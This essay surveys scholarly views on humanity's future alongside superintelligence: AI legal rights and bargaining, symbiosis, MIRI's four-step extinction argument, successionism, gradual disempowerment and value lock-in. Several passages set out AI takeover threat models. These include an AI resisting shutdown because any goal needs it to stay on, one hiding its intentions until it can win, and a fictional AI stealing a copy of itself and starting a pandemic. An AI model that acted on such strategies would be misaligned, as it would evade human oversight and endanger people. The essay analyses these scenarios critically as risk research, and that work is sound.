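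Making the settlement last would be harder, because humans would strike the bargain while they could still do some damage and then depend on it after the AI had grown too strong for that damage to matter. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and building a "dead hand", a system that would wreck the production of advanced chips if humans were defeated and so make victory less valuable. They concede that if an AI could win with almost no losses and needed nothing from people, humans would die whether or not it had rights.

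Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs the inexpensive things they seem to want, a more modest idea with a similar limit. Some existing models, for example, may want to avoid being retired or to keep a voice through a blog. Meeting such wants might remove a motive for rebellion for a while, but AIs that have them would still be likely to take control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. Bargaining therefore looks much more useful during the transition than after it. Salib and Goldstein say that even a superintelligence might need human work for a long time. Whether it would depends on what it runs short of, which nobody can know yet.

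### Symbiosis

Other writers hope for a closer tie than trade. Lovelock argued that machines would need living things to cool the planet, although this would give them a reason to keep forests rather than people. Salib and Goldstein mention the "cleaner" fish that can safely enter a predator's mouth to eat the debris on its teeth. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a superintelligence, unlike the predator, might invent a replacement for the help it receives.

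Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, imagined a society of humans, machines and mixtures of the two, each with its own outlook. Members could borrow parts of one another's outlooks, and cooperation would be voluntary. Instead of fixed governments, they would form temporary coalitions like those of volunteers on open-source software projects. All of this would depend on resources being so abundant that nobody had to compete for them. The sunlight argument directly challenges that condition, since any amount of energy would be scarce for a mind that could always use more.

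In 2025 Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and colleagues proposed "co-alignment". Most alignment research tries to fit AI to human values, whereas they want humans and superintelligence to work out shared values and rules together, over many rounds. Humans would oversee the AI and make the ultimate decisions, and the AI would also be motivated to care about people by its own self-awareness and empathy. If this worked, it would give the AI a reason to keep people around after it stopped needing them, which trade can't do. But the framework is untested, and nobody knows how to give a superintelligence reliable empathy. The AI would also be better at persuasion than humans. After many rounds, human values might have changed more than the AI's, and humans might use their final say to approve whatever the AI had taught them to want.

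Hiroshi Yamakawa, a Japanese AI researcher, starts from a gloomier scenario, in which superintelligence already has more influence than humans can control. His research programme, "Post-Singularity Symbiosis", would study what the superintelligence is likely to want, look for ways to steer it towards treating humans well, and help people adapt to living beside it. This is a sensible precaution, and some of the work could begin now. But the programme is closer to preparing for life under a foreign power than to a bargain between equals, and the steering would have to start while people still had some influence.

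### Whose law would apply

The trading scheme depends on courts that can make an AI pay what it owes. Humans would also write the rules. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their affairs private, and would let the law penalise AIs that bought weapons or political influence. They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. AIs would be rather like foreign companies, with money and lawyers but no part in the legislature, so the scheme is some way from a world in which neither side rules the other.

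In *From Slaves to Synths*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) argues that most legal systems could make an AI a legal person, an entity that can hold rights and duties, but that none should do so yet. Companies are legal persons, but a court can trace their decisions to human beings. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. This objection applies less to the trading scheme, since its AIs would own property, but a firm could still set up AIs with hardly any money to take the blame for its mistakes.

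Chesterman lists four ways in which states could respond:

- reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions
- make it a crime to build self-aware or self-replicating machines
- let AIs act on behalf of humans, but never in their own name
- agree an international charter, so that no country grants or refuses recognition in a way that unsettles the rest

The third is the closest to existing practice, because the law already recognises contracts that software makes for its owner. But an AI that can't earn anything for itself has nothing to lose by attacking, so Salib and Goldstein want to let AIs earn for themselves. Chesterman would wait for a machine to show sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability, but Salib and Goldstein would not, because an AI might fight for its goals whether or not it felt anything.

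If they are right about the danger, AI rights should not wait for consciousness. They are less convincing on what happens if the rights turn out to be a mistake. They expect people to override the rights after a frightening incident. But by then AIs might own large businesses and employ millions of people, and revoking their rights could be too disruptive for governments that already find it hard to let one big bank fail.

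Chesterman asks whether human law would remain sovereign if a true superintelligence existed. Licences, fines and lawsuits depend on a state's ability to compel obedience, and a superintelligence might foresee and defeat every attempt. The issue could then become "not whether we recognize AI under law, but whether they will recognize us". If a court ordered a superintelligence to pay a billion dollars and it refused, somebody would have to seize its assets, probably with the help of other AIs. Those AIs would have to be willing to enforce a human judgment against another AI.

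Law can work to some extent without an enforcer. There is no world police force, but most states keep most of their treaties because they want other states to go on dealing with them. A superintelligence might respect human property and contracts for the same reason. But a party that obeys the law only while it finds this useful can also demand better terms. As AIs grew stronger, the law would increasingly reflect what they wanted, and humans would influence it only as far as they still had something to offer or withhold.

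## The view that no humans would remain

Every kind of coexistence described so far requires humans to survive, and some writers think they wouldn't. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects a superintelligence to kill everyone and wants governments to stop companies from building one. Successionists can accept that humans will disappear and still welcome what comes next.

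The existing labels for these views can be misleading. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe an "extinction doctrine" that also covers permanent disempowerment, so some who hold it expect people to survive without power. Their "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over many of the tasks people do while human civilisation carries on, and is unrelated to successionism.

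### Extinction as the default

MIRI's *The Problem*, published in 2025, argues in four steps:

1. AI will not stop improving at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and pursue them stubbornly.
3. Those goals will very probably be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and its president, Nate Soares, make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think nobody can build safe superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, though they don't think it is impossible in principle.

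MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Other researchers quoted in the essay are less sure. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has said he would tell governments the risk is 10% within 20 years, but he has also said he thinks it is above 50%. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, once put it somewhere between 10% and 90%.

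Since all four steps have to hold, someone would need to be about 97% sure of each, assuming the ones before it, to reach a total of 90%. At 80% per step, the total falls to 41%, which would still be an appalling risk.

### Whether AI stops at the human level

MIRI argues that AI can surpass human ability, partly on evidence from the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to winning every match against the best. One system, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training, without using any human games. AI also has an advantage in hardware, because transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limits the size of a baby's brain.

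A common objection in 2025 was that AI progress had stalled. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* found "no signs" of improvement as rapid as that of 2022 and 2023. Later developments have made this objection outdated, and Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts found that most experts had expected too little progress.

A better objection, raised by one reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, is that AIs about as good as people might exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones. By the time a superintelligence appeared, the world would already have millions of capable AIs, some of them perhaps working on safety. The person who replied agreed on most major points and leaned towards rewriting the text. The objection does not refute the first step of the argument, but it matters a good deal for the others.

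### Whether it would pursue goals

In MIRI's view, having a goal doesn't require feelings. The chess program Stockfish "wants" to win only in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead to winning, whatever its opponent does. Long, difficult projects require the same persistence, and companies are training AI to carry them out.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, objects that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that people can control how AI behaves by designing it well. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analyses hundreds of interviews, including his. Other interviewees add that humans seek dominance because of natural selection, which AI has not been through.

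MIRI answers that a dangerous AI would not need such an instinct. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on, keeps its present aims and has more resources. An AI trying to push a ball up a hill would therefore treat a person who wanted to turn it off much like a wall in its way.

Stockfish is an awkward example because its calculations cover only the chessboard, so it never tries to stop anyone from closing the laptop. A superintelligence that only answered questions might be similarly harmless. But an AI that ran a company for ten years would have to plan around everything that could interrupt its work, including its owners. LeCun is right that nobody has to build this second kind of system, but it is the kind that would make the most money.

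### Whether the goals would be wrong

Engineers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until a modern AI behaves well in training. They don't write its goals into it, and nobody can read its aims from the numbers. MIRI divides the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue, and inner alignment means getting that goal, or any chosen goal, into the system. MIRI regards inner alignment as the more basic difficulty. Evolution, for example, selected our ancestors for having surviving offspring, but people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which now leads them to junk food.

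Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that AI companies, unlike evolution, have engineers who can pause the process, run clever tests and make changes. The companies also have to sell useful products and obey the law, and AI systems could help with the safety research.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can test an AI only while it is too weak to kill them. They compare relying on those tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. They also claim that an AI clever enough to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right.

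This last claim is too sweeping. A computer program can check every step of a formal proof, so people can accept the proof without trusting its author. No program can check whether a mind has good intentions, but researchers could still use AI for the parts of safety work that they can check themselves, such as looking for faults in a test or repeating an experiment. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out that near-future systems will be clever enough to contribute useful ideas and safe enough to use.

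Kraus also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and the first one that could kill everyone. If ability rose gradually, each generation of AI could help make the next one safe. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, similarly finds their book full of "premises that aren't fully explained".

Gradual progress would help but wouldn't remove the problem. At some point, an AI would have a real chance of taking over for the first time. Even if it were only slightly more able than its predecessor, it would have a new reason to behave differently, because rebellion could now succeed. How worried we should be depends on whether AIs already behave differently when they think nobody is watching. A later section covers the experiments on this.

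### Whether wrong goals would be lethal

MIRI gives three reasons why a superintelligence that was merely indifferent to people would kill them. It would want the resources they live on, as Yudkowsky argues in the case of sunlight. It would want to get rid of rivals, and humans could become dangerous by building a second superintelligence. Even if it did not see people as a threat, its factories might multiply so fast that their heat and waste made the planet uninhabitable within months.

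MIRI pictures a superintelligence as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people do. They would do nearly two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that they couldn't invent things 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time. But it expects them to rely on simulation and to work with tiny machines or microbes, which would let them run experiments much faster.

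Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security at AI companies and laboratories would make each step harder. Cheap AI monitors could read a suspect system's memory and emails, and billions of other capable AIs might oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans couldn't steer those AIs either, so they might cooperate with each other and exclude humans.

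One of the podcast guests in Truong and colleagues' study objects that AI depends on people to keep its power stations and chip factories running, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would stop working too, and some humans would survive. This is a good argument against an early attack, but MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself indispensable, or stay hidden, until it can win. It could wait until robots were able to do the maintenance.

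These objections show that takeover might be harder than the book suggests, especially for the first systems that are only moderately superhuman. They are less reassuring about much stronger ones. Kraus also found it implausible that the world would do as little about AI as it does in Sable's story. He has been partly right so far, since the British prime minister and OpenAI's leaders have both called for limits, but nobody has yet stopped the AI race.

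The fourth step contains two claims, that a misaligned superintelligence would take control and that it would then kill everyone. The second is weaker because, as Redwood Research argues, sparing people would take so little of a superintelligence's resources that even slight concern for them might be enough. To conclude that humans would go extinct, MIRI has to assume that the AI would not care about them at all, or that it would kill them while taking over.

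### What a believer in coexistence has to deny

Anyone who asks what life alongside a superintelligence would be like already accepts that AI can surpass the human level. To believe that coexistence would last, they must reject at least one of the other three steps.

Supporters of rule by a trusted AI have to deny that its goals would be wrong, because their plan gives it power over everyone. Salib and Goldstein deny only that wrong goals must lead to war, because their trading scheme is meant for AIs with goals humans don't share. People who want humans to stay in control could hope for aligned AI, or for a superintelligence that answers questions without pursuing goals in the world. If they don't rely on that hope, they need some way to stop companies from building any other kind.

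On present evidence, extinction is the easiest part of the argument to doubt, because it depends on the most specific assumption about what an AI would care about. But a superintelligence might spare people for the reasons Redwood Research gives and still run the world without them. To keep directing their own history, people would need to align a superintelligence or constrain it, and MIRI's case against either working is much stronger than its case that everyone would die.

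MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence from being built. It proposes that governments prepare an "off switch", meaning the chip monitoring and legal powers needed to shut down leading AI projects, and then halt progress until scientists agree that going further is safe. It thinks that could take generations of research.

### Humanity's children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave successionism its best-known image in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He predicted that intelligent machines would inherit human culture and then outgrow the people who made them. Genes would no longer be the main thing one generation passed to the next. Moravec also hoped some people could join the machines by having a machine copy their brains piece by piece.

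Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), now makes the argument in more general terms. In September 2025 he explained to Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, why he thinks "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He argues that:

- No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can decide for everyone how the world should be run.
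- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

MIRI would agree with most of this and draw the opposite lesson about what to do. But the lack of a world government does not make succession inevitable. Countries with no common ruler still phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The link between intelligence and power is also weak among humans, since physicists seldom rule countries, though it looks much stronger between species.

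Sutton wants people to welcome the change. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars and their planets, life, and designed beings. He says that animals and people copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds will understand intelligence and so be able to improve it. At a talk in February 2026, he called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", to be embraced with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" (Sutton, 2026, *The future of AI*). According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he has also called the outcome an "unalloyed good", although he admitted to Patel that succession could go badly.

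MIRI's account of training, in which engineers grow today's AIs without understanding what results, raises a problem for this scheme. If the account is right, engineers are making minds in much the way that parents make children, which Sutton counts as part of the old stage. They would have designed the training process, but not yet the minds it produces.

Elon Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader. As Ginevra Davis explains in *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, March 2026), this is a small program that runs when someone turns on a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing left to do. Musk wrote in 2014 that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and in April 2025 that it increasingly appeared we were.

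Musk seems to expect succession but not to want it. The 2014 post expresses a fear, though people sometimes read it as approval. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk was still presenting his companies as a way to protect humans, who may be the only intelligent life in the universe.

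Davis takes a more favourable view of it. She finds "awe" as well as resignation in Musk's later post, and argues that being a bootloader need not be bad, since people often act as bootloaders for one another. Her example is the immigrants who arrived at Ellis Island. But those immigrants chose to go, and most of them lived to see their children grow up. Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and the extinction that MIRI's argument describes would not be voluntary at all.

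She also thinks humans can probably do nothing to make sure superintelligence goes well, because by definition it will act in ways they can't conceive of. This doesn't follow. Nobody can predict Stockfish's next move, but its programmers chose its goal, and anyone can predict that it will win. MIRI's argument about wrong goals is a better reason for her pessimism.

### What the successors would have to be like

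The definition of a civilisation stage does not require the society to be human. If machines took over the factories, the laboratories and the government, and every human then died, successionists could fairly say that a new stage had begun. Whether that stage would be worth having depends on further assumptions.

Successionists must believe either that the machines would have experiences or that a universe can be valuable without any. If machines can't be conscious, the new civilisation might send probes to other stars and prove beautiful theorems without anyone enjoying any of it. Sutton appears to think that at least some AIs would matter morally. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that people might in some contexts regard them more as citizens than as tools.

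It would be strange to gamble on the machines being conscious. From the outside, a machine civilisation full of conscious lives could look exactly like one with none. Scientists have no agreed test that would tell the two apart, and after the succession no humans would be left to keep looking for one.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an "alien mechanical mind" with strange purposes. Even if such a mind were conscious, it could care about nothing that people find valuable, and it might suffer. Successionists and MIRI therefore disagree about what kind of mind would replace humans, as well as whether human extinction is bad. Successionists imagine something like a brilliant child, but MIRI thinks that present methods wouldn't produce one. Someone could share Sutton's values entirely and still want to halt AI for MIRI's reasons.

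Successionists must also decide how much harm to humans the successors' good lives would excuse. Parents may be glad that their children will outlive them, but they don't think it would be fine for the children to kill them. Successionism is most plausible if humans dwindle peacefully over centuries, as in Tegmark's "descendants" scenario. Anyone who welcomed a sudden extinction would have to think that creating new happy minds makes up for killing eight billion people. Sutton's appeal to "the point of view of the universe" can't settle this, since the universe has no preferences. People who set aside their attachment to humans, as he asks, would still have to decide what to value instead.

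### Protector or successor

Truong and colleagues, three management scholars, tried to find out where people's reasoning about AI risk divides. They collected 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview show, up to April 2025. Two language models broke the guests' arguments into premises, including unstated ones, and a third combined the results. This produced 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects.

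Of the 82 conclusions about extinction, 43 were pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral. The models compared every pessimistic argument with every optimistic one and found real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. They then looked for the earliest premise on which each pair split. About 37% split over what causes what, 27% over forecasts and 1% over moral values. The researchers think the deepest division is between people who see AI as something humans design and people who expect its behaviour to emerge in ways nobody planned.

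The 1% figure may be unreliable. All of those pairs come from only 69 conclusions, so one badly extracted argument could affect dozens of comparisons. More importantly, speakers across the whole collection left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, and the models had to fill them in. Whoever the speaker is, a model would tend to add the premise that human extinction is bad, which some successionists reject.

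The moral disagreement is clearer when Truong and colleagues sort a broader set of arguments by how they work. On whether AI would be humanity's protector or its successor, they count 20 optimistic chains of reasoning, of seven kinds, and 16 pessimistic ones, of six kinds. The table gives five of the thirteen kinds.

| Argument | Counted as | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would solve threats such as nuclear war and engineered diseases | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
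| AI would carry Earth's life and human legacy into space, even if humans died | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| AI would make humans obsolete and become the successor species | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
| Losing every conscious mind would destroy all value | Pessimistic | 3 | 2 |
| Machines would outlast humans, who are too fragile to survive | Pessimistic | 2 | 2 |

The argument about carrying life into space and the argument about outlasting humans contain nearly the same forecast, in which machines that can hibernate and repair themselves continue after biological humans are gone. Only one set of speakers finds this hopeful. Calling a chain optimistic therefore does not mean that people survive in it. Counting two further chains about sending DNA and human knowledge into space, speakers in at least six of the 20 optimistic chains find some consolation in a future without humans on Earth.

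These counts don't measure how common successionism is, because they cover only people one podcaster chose to interview, about 88% of them men. But they do illustrate how it can be mistaken for ordinary optimism about technology. One guest goes further than the rest, arguing that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease because an AI would probably kill humans for some higher purpose. If MIRI is right about how training works, the AI's purpose could just as easily be worthless.

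## The view that humans survive but their history stops

Human history could also end with everyone still alive, through the loss of human authorship or through lock-in. The two have different causes, and some remedies for one would make the other more likely.

### Harari on culture and bureaucracy

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has done much to popularise the fear that humans will lose authorship of their history. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, which first appeared in *The Economist* in April 2023, he wrote that AI could end human history, then narrowed the claim: "Not the end of history, just the end of its human-dominated part." Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* credited the essay with a more sophisticated argument than the usual Luddite scare.

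Harari defines history as the interaction between biology and culture. People have needs, such as food and sex, and their religions and laws shape how they meet those needs. Until now, humans have created all culture. The printing press and the radio spread human ideas but could not create new ones, whereas AI can write new stories, laws and scriptures. After a few decades of this, people might be living "inside the dreams of an alien intelligence".

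But people have always lived in a culture that others made. A medieval peasant had no hand in writing the Bible or the law of inheritance. Even if AI wrote much of the culture, people might still choose which songs, laws and religions to keep. Harari replies that AI could influence that choice too. He argues that debating abortion with a chatbot is pointless because it has no opinion to change, while the chatbot can learn from each exchange how to change yours. He also cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after claiming in 2022 that a chatbot had become sentient, though one engineer is weak evidence of what billions of people would do.

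In his 2024 book *Nexus*, Harari argues that human power always comes from large numbers of people cooperating through institutions such as banks, courts and armies. An AI that worked inside those institutions could therefore become powerful without building anything of its own. In an interview with Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari gives the example of a top corporate tax lawyer, who would be helpless alone on the savannah but within the American legal system is more powerful than all the world's lions. He expects "AI bureaucrats" to decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place, and which building an air force bombs. People could switch off one faulty system, he says, but they could not shut down every hospital, school and army at once.

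A reviewer in The Spectator objects that Harari attributes human decisions to machines. Harari treats the massacres of the Rohingya in Myanmar as a turning point because Facebook's algorithms had spread false stories about the Rohingya. But Facebook chose not to change those algorithms or hire enough moderators. The reviewer is right about Myanmar, because a decision that people have delegated remains partly theirs as long as they could realistically take it back, and Facebook could have done so within weeks. Harari's argument is stronger for a bank that has dismissed its loan officers and could not open the next day without its AI.

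Harari now thinks the change is close. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he told the editor of *The Economist* that humanity might have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028, and that AIs will take control of the financial system. He is less clear about why the people to whom banks and governments belong would keep giving decisions away until they had none left to make.

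### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation in which no AI rebels and nobody chooses to hand over control. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions have also always needed people to run, so they have had to keep enough people fed, trained and willing to work. The second reason may matter more, and it is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without humans.

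In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to pay for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and he pays for it with his own. If AI did the work, most of the money now paid in wages would stop going to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. Firms that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to rivals that used AI to decide faster. The change could start before AI was able to do the work. A student who expects AI to do the accounts by the time she qualifies might not train as an accountant, and firms that couldn't find accountants would buy the AI sooner.

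Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In "relative disempowerment", people live well on shares or state payments while their part in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In "absolute disempowerment", they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI-run firms outbid them. The first could look like a boom. In one simplified model they sketch, wages rise for years as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before it is complete. If that is roughly right, Dean Ball's observation that people have kept their jobs so far is weak evidence that they will keep them.

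The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed human minds to survive. Recipes and trades spread because they helped the people who learned them. Harmful ideas spread too, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. Once AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread among machines however much it harmed people.

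Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and all of this ended up in the training data of later models. An unrelated model from another company will now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting, and companies usually take steps to prevent this. The example shows a pattern of behaviour passing between machines against their makers' wishes. But Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it hardly shows that culture doesn't need a human audience. This part of the argument has the least evidence of the three.

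States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers into sharing power. They add that the demand for skilled workers and willing soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and those people may refuse to shoot. "Rentier states", which live on oil or other income that does not depend on their citizens' work, come closest to not needing their people and tend to be less accountable to them.

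### A state that lives on AI profits

A hypothetical country illustrates how the incentives would change. Its ten million adults earn a total of $500 billion a year, its AI companies make $100 billion in profit, and the government taxes both at 30%. Twenty years later, AI does nearly all the work. Wages have fallen to $50 billion and AI profits have risen to $2,000 billion. The government still takes 30% of wages, but only 20% of the profits, because the companies could move abroad.

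| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | $150 billion | $15 billion |
| Tax from AI profits | $30 billion | $400 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 83% | 4% |
| Revenue lost in a one-month general strike | $12.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Extra revenue if better schools raise wages by 10% | $15 billion | $1.5 billion |

Everyone seems to have gained. The government could pay each adult $25,000 a year and still have $165 billion left, nearly as much as its entire previous budget.

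Suppose the better schools would cost $10 billion a year. They used to pay for themselves, so even a government that cared only about money would have built them. Now they would lose $8.5 billion a year. A general strike that once cost the treasury 7% of its annual revenue now costs it 0.3%. But the AI companies can put 96% of the revenue at risk by threatening to leave, so ministers will listen to them. The $250 billion that goes to citizens brings in very little revenue, and ministers can withhold it from people who protest.

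Ministers would still have to win elections, and ten million voters would have a strong interest in those payments. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

These are good counterexamples, but both countries still depend on people. The police officers, soldiers and taxpayers who protect pensioners are often their children, and expect to retire one day themselves. Norway still needs its people to work and pay tax. Nobody knows whether votes alone would protect a population that had nothing else to withhold, especially from a government whose AI could spot a protest before it started. Norway's example does suggest that a country would do better to strengthen its democracy before the money arrives than after.

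### How the losses add up

If one institution began to fail people, another might protect them. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such influence can also work against people. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape the law and public attitudes. AI companies with far more money could do the same, win looser rules, and earn still more.

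Solving one problem can also create another. The hypothetical government replaced its citizens' lost wages with payments, which gave it new power over them. If people asked the state to protect them from AI propaganda, officials would have to decide what counted as propaganda. Giving voters more direct power over the state would make it more vulnerable to the people or AI systems best at changing voters' minds.

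This reply is a little weaker than it seems. If institutions can influence each other in either direction, a healthy state could also correct a bad economy. To show that the decline would be steady, Kulveit and colleagues must also claim that the incentives in all three areas push in the same direction. Their reason is competition, the same pressure that would lead a bank to drop its human loan reviewers. Those who resist it fall behind, and so have less influence on what happens next.

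They think this could lead to extinction, because people who can't command resources may be unable to feed themselves. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, whose own estimate in 2024 was a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out as a result, on top of other risks from AI. But humans could stop shaping their history long before anyone starved, or even if nobody ever did.

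### Would aligned AI prevent it?

One objection to this view is that handing work to machines doesn't matter if they do what people want, because people would still direct the work. A shareholder whose AI runs the company still owns the company, and a citizen whose AI reads every bill can follow politics more closely than before.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that society can drift away from what people want even while each AI system follows its instructions. Suppose a thousand shareholders each tell their AIs to maximise returns. Each AI obeys, and together they close every business that sells to people with no income. None of the shareholders asked for that outcome, and any who told their AIs to hold back would have lost money without preventing it. Human-run markets already produce similar results, such as overfished seas.

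That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks obedient machines are enough, but it is less convincing if AI can also help people cooperate. The thousand AIs might foresee the problem, warn their owners, and negotiate an agreement that all of them would sign. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with the competition.

AI delegates would most help the people who have good ones. In the invented country, an ordinary citizen with $25,000 a year might be able to afford an AI that was very clever by today's standards but much weaker than a company's. If AI remains aligned with its owners, a likely outcome is that a few owners direct events while everyone else watches. Those owners would be human, but most people would have lost their part in shaping history.

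*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people steadily lose power. That assumption is questionable, because a country in which half the workforce lost its income within ten years might have riots, bank failures or a new government that banned the technology. Any of these could stop this loss of power. A violent enough crisis could also speed it up, if a frightened government gave AI control of the police. So the later stages may not be gradual, even if the early ones go as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

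The paper proposes measurements that could help people notice the process in time, including the share of economic output that comes from AI, how many large business decisions AI makes, and whether people can still understand new laws. It also concedes that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Limits on AI would cost money, and a country that adopted them alone would fall behind, so an international agreement would be necessary. A lasting agreement on this scale would need someone to enforce it.

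### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the strongest kind of enforcer a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It can defeat any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the main features of its territory, such as taxes and borders.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligence. It could even be a moral code, if its followers all treated one another better than outsiders and so gave outsiders a reason to join. A singleton need not interfere much, and a superintelligence acting as a Night Watchman would count as one.

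Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from hunting bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. But the trend has had large reversals. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, mainly because empires broke up. Bostrom also gives a reason that does not depend on the trend, which is that one group might get far ahead in AI and stop everyone else from catching up.

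A singleton produces lock-in only if its values stay the same. A world republic, for example, could be a singleton and still rewrite its laws every year. *What is lock-in?* gives a similar definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, in which values are locked in when they belong to a singleton run by artificial general intelligence and do not change over time.

No human government has made its rule permanent. Hitler said his Reich would last a thousand years, and it lasted twelve. Bostrom lists several ways the outside world limits the damage a bad state can do. Rivals can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, foreign technology can get in, and the example of happier countries can encourage reform. A singleton, meaning a single power that governs the whole world, would face none of these outside pressures. But it could still fall because its rulers grow old, quarrel over the succession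 or change their minds.

### Keeping values fixed

Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would remove these internal weaknesses. They think it would be technically possible, with this technology, to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them "for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". Their argument leaves open whether anyone would want to do this.

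The first requirement is to store the values without error. Any single copy of a file will eventually go wrong, but a computer can keep several copies, compare them regularly and replace any that disagree with the majority. The original is then safe unless most of the copies fail between two checks. If there are n copies, with n odd, and each fails independently with probability p, the chance of that is:

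P = Σ C(n,k)·p^k·(1−p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n copies fail. Suppose the storage is poor, so that each copy has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and the computer compares the copies once a year.

| Copies | Chance that most fail in the same year | Average wait until that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 years |
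| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 2.3 billion years |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | 1.7 trillion years |

Four extra copies lengthen the wait from billions of years to more than a trillion. Storage therefore takes few resources, and better equipment or more frequent checks would reduce the amount needed.

The meaning of a text can change even when its wording stays the same. The American constitution has forbidden "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, but judges have changed their view of which punishments those are. The founders of a regime could avoid this by using a digital mind, which can be saved and copied like any other computer file. They could store one that understood exactly what they meant. Whenever a new question came up, officials would start a fresh copy, get its ruling and then delete it, so that the interpreter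 never grew older or picked up new ideas.

The last requirement is enforcement. Human soldiers can mutiny and officials can take bribes, but a regime could run its police and army on AI systems that it regularly checked against stored originals, as with the files. It would have no heirs who might fail it and no young officers who might stop believing in its cause.

### What could break a lock-in

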